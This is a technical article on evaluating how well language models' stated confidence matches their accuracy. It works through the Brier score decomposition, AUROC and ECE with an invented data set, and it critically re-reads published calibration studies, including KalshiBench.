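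Training a model to be calibrated doesn't necessarily spread out its confidence values. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared difference between confidence and outcome. The ECE fell, but the model's stated confidence still clustered at a few high values and got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They attribute this to the model rarely producing low confidence values during training, which can only reward values the model produces.

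Widely spread confidence can be uninformative too. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its curve was almost flat. Confidence is useful when the answers are spread across different confidence levels and the curve rises between those levels.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy combined these two requirements in a single number, resolution, when he split the Brier score into three parts in 1973. Suppose that at level k a model states confidence sₖ and is right a share aₖ of the time, and that these answers make up a share wₖ of the total. By the formula for the expected cost of a single answer in the first section, the average squared error at that level is (sₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the levels gives

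Brier score = Σ wₖ(sₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first sum is the calibration error. To split the second, write ā for the overall accuracy. The average of aₖ is ā, and the average of aₖ² is ā² plus the variance of aₖ between levels, so

Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ) = ā(1 − ā) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)²

The last sum is the resolution, and ā(1 − ā) is called the uncertainty. Therefore

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

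Here are the contributions of each level in the invented data set:

| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Share correct | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.0006 | 0.0041 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.782 | 0.0053 | 0.0074 |

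The uncertainty is 0.782 × 0.218 = 0.1705, and the whole score is

0.0053 − 0.0074 + 0.1705 = 0.1684

Calibration error is the average squared distance from the diagonal. Many papers call it "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy. It depends only on that accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

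The invented model therefore scores only 0.0021 better than it would by always stating a confidence of 0.782. Its resolution is about 4% of the maximum. That maximum equals the uncertainty, and reaching it would require the answers at each confidence level to be all right or all wrong. More than half of the model's resolution comes from the 100 answers with a stated confidence of 0.5.

Noise in the reported confidence increases calibration error and reduces resolution. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.69, noise raised the Brier score by 0.0064, of which 0.0020 was calibration error and 0.0044 was lost resolution. Rescaling the reports, so that 0.80 becomes 0.74, removes only the calibration error. Averaging repeated reports reduces both losses.

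Small samples inflate resolution just as they inflate ECE, because accuracy differs between levels by chance. If a model with K levels is equally accurate at all of them, its measured resolution still averages (K − 1)ā(1 − ā)/N. This average is 0.0007 for the invented data set. With 200 answers, it would be 0.0034, nearly half of the data set's measured resolution.

The split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which used ten equal-width bins, the three terms combined differed from the actual Brier score for stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006. This gap is as large as the whole calibration error in the example. Using one bin per stated confidence value avoids the problem, and so does Dimitriadis and colleagues' version of the split, which is based on their pooled curve.

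Rain forecasts for Niamey show why resolution and calibration are worth measuring separately. The European weather centre's forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the overall frequency of rain. But its resolution was 0.044, higher than the 0.032 and 0.030 of two rival forecasts with better Brier scores. It separated wet days from dry ones better than they did, but its probabilities didn't match how often it rained.

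### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. In the notation of *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), where C⁺ and C⁻ are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer,

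AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½P(C⁺ = C⁻)

The invented data set has 782 × 218 = 170,476 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 53.2% of them, the two tie in 20.3%, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 26.5%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.532 + 0.203/2 = 0.634. It would be 0.5 if every answer had the same confidence, and 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

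AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it can't detect overconfidence. It would stay at 0.634 if the model stated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% instead of its five actual levels. AUROC can also make a nearly constant signal look informative. The small models that mostly reported confidence at the top of the scale had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, which exceeded the chance level of 0.5 only because of the few answers with lower stated confidence.

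*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the AUROC of stated confidence for 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions and found values from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Missing replies can badly distort the AUROC. An earlier version of the study gave GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530, but 980 of its 1,500 confidences were a default of 50 that the software had filled in. On the confidences the model actually stated, the AUROC was 0.800.

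AUROC is unstable when a model makes few errors, because each pair of answers it compares must include a wrong one. It can also rise without any improvement in the model's assessment of its own answers. AUROC was 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at the 321 questions that the older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. The newer model answered 83% of them correctly, but its confidence on the rest fell by less than three points, so the improvement on these questions was mostly in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 35% of the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had got wrong with the same level of confidence, and its confidence on the rest fell by eight points.

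### Signals with a low ECE and little resolution

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several measures of confidence for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on about 10,700 questions, nearly all about a passage supplied with the question. One measure was the model's stated confidence, which took only eight different values. Another came from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right.

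| | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Constant at overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The classifier has the worst ECE of the three but is by far the most useful. If users want 95% of the answers they accept without review to be right, the classifier lets them accept 62% of all answers. No threshold on stated confidence gives them even 90% right. Rescaling corrected the classifier's underconfidence without changing how it ranked the answers, so the same kind of rescaling could not have improved the ranking by stated confidence. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers, while stated confidence involved no such training.

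In a preregistered audit, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg found a similar conflict between ECE and resolution. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on three sets of factual questions and three sets of maths problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, 100 of them for the final test. They asked the models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero.

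If the formats measured the same thing, they should rank the answers similarly. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but the number correlated with the label at 0.126 and with the choice to answer at −0.069. The label and the choice correlated at 0.247. The number's correlations were low partly because the numbers hardly varied, with 87% of them at 90 or higher. But this lack of variation doesn't explain the models' choices. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

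The researchers also compared stated confidence with two other signals, agreement among ten sampled answers and a classifier trained on internal activations. They had predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest, but on the pooled test questions the differences were small enough to be chance. For 842 questions, from ten of the 30 combinations, all three signals were available:

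| | ECE (ten bins) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of agreement but also half the resolution. Compared with stated confidence, agreement's worse calibration raised its Brier score by 0.006, but its better resolution lowered it by 0.032, so agreement had the lower score overall. It used about ten times as much compute.

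The low ECE of stated confidence is weak evidence that the models' own probabilities were well calibrated, because for this comparison the researchers assigned each label a fixed probability and then calibrated the results on other questions. The models got only 28% of the 842 questions right, so their raw numbers, mostly 90 or more, would almost certainly have looked severely overconfident.

The resolution of 0.032 may also overstate how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a single question set. The researchers calibrated each combination of model and question set separately, so a signal could gain resolution just by reflecting how hard the set was. The models are also small, with at most seven billion parameters, and date from 2024, so the exact ratio may not hold for current models.

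### When to use the Brier score instead of ECE

The Brier score is the better measure for choosing between confidence signals for the same answers, such as stated confidence and agreement, or two wordings of the confidence question. Because the answers are the same, the uncertainty term is too, so any difference in score comes from calibration and resolution. Unlike ECE, the Brier score doesn't give a perfect score to a signal that always reports the average accuracy. Replacing the invented model's reports with its average accuracy, 0.782, reduces its ECE to zero but worsens its Brier score from 0.1684 to 0.1705.

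If graded answers are available for rescaling, researchers should fit the rescaling on some questions and compare the rescaled scores on others. In the tests by Alves and Vermeersch, stated confidence had a slightly better Brier score than the classifier before rescaling and a much worse one after it.

Comparing models is harder because the uncertainty term depends on each model's own answers, so it can differ even on identical questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 0.103 on the benchmark of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, which ranks models by Brier score. If each model had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, they would have scored about 0.182 and 0.143. Claude's stated confidence improved its score by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, but Gemini matched Claude's score because it got more questions right.

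Brier scores can be misleading when compared across different question sets. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated predictions of who has osteoporosis, which is rare, and who smokes, which is much more common. Osteoporosis predictions that were ten percentage points too high typically had a better (lower) score, 0.064, than perfect smoking predictions, 0.168.

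A Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error. In another of Hoessly's simulations, predictions that were all 0.1 too high scored 0.176, and so did predictions that were 0.1 too high or too low at random. The score also adds no special penalty for false certainty. When an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an expected score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 expected from stating 75%. A user who never checks answers stated at 100% might still much prefer the model to state 75%. Claims about calibration therefore need the curve or the calibration error as well as the Brier score.

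## Deciding whether the miscalibration is genuine

When a paper calls a model miscalibrated, it may be making any of three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- **The reports missed the observed frequencies on this test.** Graded answers are enough to show this. It is true of almost every curve, because even a perfectly calibrated model rarely lands exactly on the diagonal.
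- **The reports would miss on new questions of the same kind.** This takes a gap too large for chance, or a correction that still helps on questions that played no part in fitting it.
- **The model's underlying estimates are biased.** This also requires ruling out grading errors, question selection and noise in the reports.

A user deciding which answers to double-check only needs to know whether the miscalibration would recur, whatever its cause. The cause matters to people who want to fix the model or draw conclusions about how well it can estimate its own accuracy.

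A model can also be miscalibrated without a visible gap in its curve. Suppose a model states 80% confidence and is right 75% of the time, but a lenient grader marks a fifth of its wrong answers right. The observed accuracy is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

### Patterns and their possible causes

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
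| Average confidence above accuracy | Right answers marked wrong; questions kept because models failed them; estimates too high | Regrade a sample of the "wrong" answers by hand; run the model on unfiltered questions |
| Curve flatter than the diagonal | Noise in the reports; estimates too extreme; grading errors in both directions | Ask again about the same answers and compare the correlation with the slope |
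| Dip only at the top | Rounding up to 100%; faulty answer key; one badly judged subject; false certainty | Plot 95, 99 and 100% separately; regrade the errors; ask again about these answers |
| One stray bin | Chance; a bin edge; a number used as a stock reply; one subject or format | Draw a consistency band; move the edges; collect new answers at that level |

Several causes can act at once, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. Grading is the best place to start, because regrading takes little work and grading errors distort every later check.

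### The running example

In the invented data set of 1,000 answers, the mean gap is 0.038. Its standard error follows from the Brier score:

standard error = √((Brier score − gap²)/N) = √((0.168 − 0.001)/1,000) = 0.013

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.013 to 0.063, so chance is a poor explanation. Mean-zero noise can't produce the gap either. The remaining possible explanations are the grading, the choice of questions and a real tendency to overestimate.

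If the grader had marked 5% of the correct answers wrong, the gap would vanish. About 41 of the 218 answers marked wrong would then be right, and a reader who regraded 50 of the 218 would find about nine correct answers. If all 50 were wrong, the grader probably misgraded less than 6% of the 218. That is at most 13 answers, and correcting them could reduce the gap by only 0.013.

Mild filtering of the questions could also explain the gap. If the benchmark's makers were 23% less likely to keep a question this model answers correctly than one it gets wrong, a model that was calibrated on average before the filtering would show the same gap of 0.038. Only a record of how they chose the questions, or the model's results on the discarded ones, could show whether this happened.

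The fitted slope is 0.58, with a standard error of about 0.09. If repeated reports correlate at 0.58, noise can explain all of the flattening (the slope's shortfall from 1), and the best diagnosis is that the model's estimates have about the right spread but are four points too high. If the reports correlate at 0.90, about three quarters of the flattening is systematic, and the estimates are too extreme as well as too high.

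The 22 wrong answers stated at 100% are worth regrading separately, since checking them all takes little time. If the errors are real, the next step is to average the model's second confidence reports on all 200 answers it first stated at 100%. An average of about 0.89, which matches their accuracy, means the certainty was mostly noise. If the average is close to 1, the model is consistently surer than it should be.

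The apparent underconfidence at 0.5 could be chance, though the overall slope suggests that it is real.

### Fitting a correction on half of the questions

A direct way to find out whether a miss would recur is to correct it and test the correction on other questions. Suppose we split the data set at random, fit a straight line to the first 500 answers and apply it to the rest. The fitted line is

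corrected confidence = 0.784 + 0.57 × (stated confidence − 0.82)

| Stated confidence | Correct in the fitting half | Corrected confidence | Share correct in the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 72 of 100 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 78 of 100 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 122 of 150 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the test half, the correction lowers the ECE from 0.068 to 0.014. A perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.03 with this many answers, so no sign of miscalibration is left. The Brier score falls from 0.169 to 0.164, an improvement of about two standard errors. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results would make the test more precise. If the model answered each question several times, all its answers to one question need to be in the same half.

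The correction works equally well whether the miscalibration comes from noise, bias or a faulty answer key, because all three recur. Its success therefore shows that the model's stated confidence would be miscalibrated again under the same conditions, but it doesn't identify the cause.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the stated confidence of small open models. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, it lowered the ECE on the held-out half from 0.568 to 0.008. Such a large miscalibration is clearly repeatable. On MMLU, Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.176 to 0.026, but histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the share correct in its bin, raised it to 0.232. With about 7,000 questions in each half, chance can hardly explain that increase, so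 the binning procedure may be the cause.

A random split tests a correction only on questions of the same kind as those used to fit it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* shows how much this matters for probabilities that models compute over a list of options. A correction for each question type lowered the average ECE of 31 of 33 model versions when the test questions came from the same pool, but helped only 21 when the researchers held out a whole question set. They also cite a Turkish model for which a correction improved calibration on the development questions but raised the error on held-out support questions from 0.027 to 0.045. A paper that claims a model is overconfident in general should therefore test its correction on a benchmark that was not used to fit it.

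### Positive evidence of bias

One approach is to rule out other explanations one by one and attribute any remaining miscalibration to bias. Some experiments test for bias directly, by changing something that shouldn't affect a model's confidence or by checking whether its stated confidence levels are consistent with each other.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, assigned personas to Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered science questions in batches of ten. In a separate prompt, without answering, they estimated how many of the ten they could get right. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates when told they were women than when told they were men, though their accuracy hardly changed. They also gave lower estimates as people under 25 or over 54 than as people in between. GPT-4o's estimates varied little. (The results for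 race are hard to use, because the introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than others and the conclusion describes it as underconfident.)

All three models also predicted much higher scores for experts than for laypeople, although their own accuracy was similar in the two roles. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because the answering prompt gave the model the role of expert or layperson, while the confidence prompt described someone called "A" and had the model estimate how many questions A could answer. A low number is a sensible guess for a layperson. Only the demographic prompts assigned the persona for both tasks, and even then the model may have been answering in character.

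The same paper contains a starker result without personas. GPT-4o got 36% of 100 hard factual questions right with each of two prompts. When it answered each batch first and then estimated its score, its estimate was 78%. When it only estimated, its estimate was 25%. The estimate changed by 53 points while accuracy stayed the same, so at least one prompt produced seriously biased reports. We can't tell from this experiment which number, if either, reflects the model's underlying estimate. On an easier set, where accuracy was 74%, the two estimates were 78% and 75%.

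Another approach, which needs no answer key, is to check whether a model's confidences can all be right at once. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions and generate rival answers to each. The model then rated its confidence in each answer in a separate prompt. At most one of several incompatible answers can be true, so if the ratings for a question add up to more than 1 on average, they are too high on average.

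The total was higher, in both mean and median, for questions the model had got wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility: a model that knows little about a claim tends to accept it because the prompt contains it. They model the bias as a factor β that is the same for all the answers to a question,

stated confidence = β × underlying confidence

and estimate β by the sum of the ratings, or 1 if the sum is smaller. Dividing by β lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171, and averaging the result with agreement among repeated answers lowered it to 0.097. For GPT-4.1 on a harder question set, division alone lowered it from 0.547 to 0.164.

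These figures use the probability the model gives to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether an answer is correct, but the researchers found similar benefits for stated numbers. The link to unfamiliarity is less certain than the excess itself, because they used wrong answers as a stand-in for claims the model knew little about. They also note that the behaviour may not be strictly irrational, since a claim's appearance in a prompt can be weak evidence for it. Noise could contribute too, because it raises ratings near zero, where most rival answers belong, and those errors accumulate in the sum.

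### Interventions inside models

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and see how its stated confidence changes. Zhao and colleagues took wrong answers that two models, each with three billion parameters, had given with high confidence. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and kept the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's tendency towards high confidence scores. They then compared activations before and after the swap and found ten components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that contributed most to the high confidence.

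They then subtracted part of the difference from those components while the model stated its confidence, leaving its answers unchanged. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, the ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. On MMLU, the best setting lowered it from 0.171 to 0.074, while a cruder method that overwrote the activations lowered it only to 0.166.

This shows that a small part of the network can raise or lower stated confidence, but not that the model has a better estimate which this part distorts. In a control experiment, a plausible wrong answer reduced the tendency towards high numbers almost as much as the true answer did (by 7.7 against 8.5 on the researchers' scale). The components therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, not whether it is correct. Any reduction in stated confidence also improves the ECE of a very overconfident model. Compared with a milder setting, the stronger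 one brought the curve closer to the diagonal (an ECE of 0.020 against 0.063) but made the confidence less informative, with a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.146).

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) comes closer to showing that a model has information it doesn't report. In three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, a linear formula applied to the activations before each answer predicted how often the model would get that question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.80. The direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that predicted stated confidence.

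Pushing Mistral-7B's activations along a confidence direction changed its average confidence on maths problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. Choosing a push for each question to make the stated confidence match the predicted accuracy lowered the ECE on maths problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models know how likely they are to be right but fail to say so. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they fitted the formula to thousands of graded attempts that showed which activations go with success, and the models had no such information. The models also stated their confidence without answering, and Miao and Ungar compared the average of 50 reports with the success rate over 50 attempts. Averaging removes noise that would affect a single report.

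Stated confidence can be partly bias and still reflect the model's assessment of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which was reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12. The researchers copied the activations from just after an answer the model was unsure of to the same place after an answer it was confident in. Its stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence didn't consistently raise or lower it. The model had evidently assessed its answer before the prompt asked for a number, and this assessment contained information that the token probabilities didn't. The experiment doesn't show that the assessment was accurate, and an informative estimate can still be too high.

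### Re-reading KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy for leading models. The benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 yes-or-no questions from the US prediction market Kalshi about events that took place after the models' training data ended. When GPT-5.2 stated 90% confidence or more, its average confidence was 95.9% and its reported accuracy was 33.7%, a gap of 62 points.

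The model got 35 of these 104 answers right (33.7%). The 95% interval for its accuracy is 25% to 43%, so the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is at least 53 points, far more than chance could produce. But a model that is right a third of the time on yes-or-no questions could do better by reversing its answers, which is a reason to check the measurement before drawing conclusions about the model.

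The column labelled accuracy in GPT-5.2's results shows how often the event happened, not how often the model was right. Multiplying the accuracy in each bin by the number of answers gives 0, 18, 24, 20, 24 and 35, which add up to 121. That matches the number of questions that resolved "yes", whereas the model got 196 of the 300 questions right.

That would be the correct comparison if the models had stated the probability of "yes", as the prompt asked. But GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one number below 50. It evidently stated confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" counted as a failure. The prompt is easy to read this way because it ends with an instruction to be correct about 70% of the time when 70% confident.

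A separate table in the paper gives the share of wrong answers above several confidence thresholds. Its averages match the bins only if numbers below 50 are reversed, so that 3% becomes 97%, which turns them into confidence in the chosen answer. The counts that fit GPT-5.2's figures best are these:

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70% | 92 | 51 | 0.55 |
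| Above 70%, up to 80% | 42 | 26 | 0.62 |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | 65 | 46 | 0.71 |
| Above 90% | 101 | 73 | 0.72 |

The curve now rises at the top instead of falling. Above 90% confidence, the gap is about 24 points (interval 16 to 33). DeepSeek-V3.2 got 5 of 34 answers wrong in that range, so its gap shrinks even more, from the reported 63 points to about 11 (interval 2 to 26).

The other models interpreted the prompt in different ways. The next table shows how many "no" answers, at least, must have come with a number of 50 or more. The last column gives the Brier score for confidence in the chosen answer, estimated from the published averages.

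| Model | "No" answers | With 50 or more | Published ECE | Mean gap | Published Brier score | Re-estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 14 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 161 | 0.284 | 0.094 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 108 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 0.346 | 0.26 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 141 | 0.298 | 0.123 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 230 | 0.395 | 0.148 | 0.433 | 0.25 |

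Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly gave the probability of "yes", had the best published ECE, and GPT-5.2, which almost never did, had the worst. The threefold range in ECE therefore reflects how the models interpreted the prompt more than how well they estimated their accuracy.

Nel also concludes that only Claude beat the score of 0.24 that a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency of "yes". The re-estimated scores don't support this, because none of the five is much more than 0.02 away from 0.24, and each has a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02.

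The conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration is also unsupported. GPT-5.2's mean gap is similar to those of Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, and Nel didn't test any model both with and without extended reasoning.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overconfidence of four of the five models. Their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy by an average of 9 to 16 points, with standard errors of just under three points. Claude's gap of 4.5 points could be chance, although about 21% of the answers it gave with over 90% confidence were wrong. The standard errors may be somewhat too small, because all the questions resolved within 46 days and some outcomes may have been related.

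Grading errors are unlikely to explain the four gaps, because Kalshi's contracts have binding rules for settling outcomes. Question selection is also an unlikely explanation, because Nel drew the questions at random from the eligible ones and didn't remove those that models could answer. Noise near the 50% limit could contribute a little. At the level Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, it would add about three points at an accuracy of 65%. The models' own overestimates probably explain the remaining gaps of roughly 6 to 13 points.
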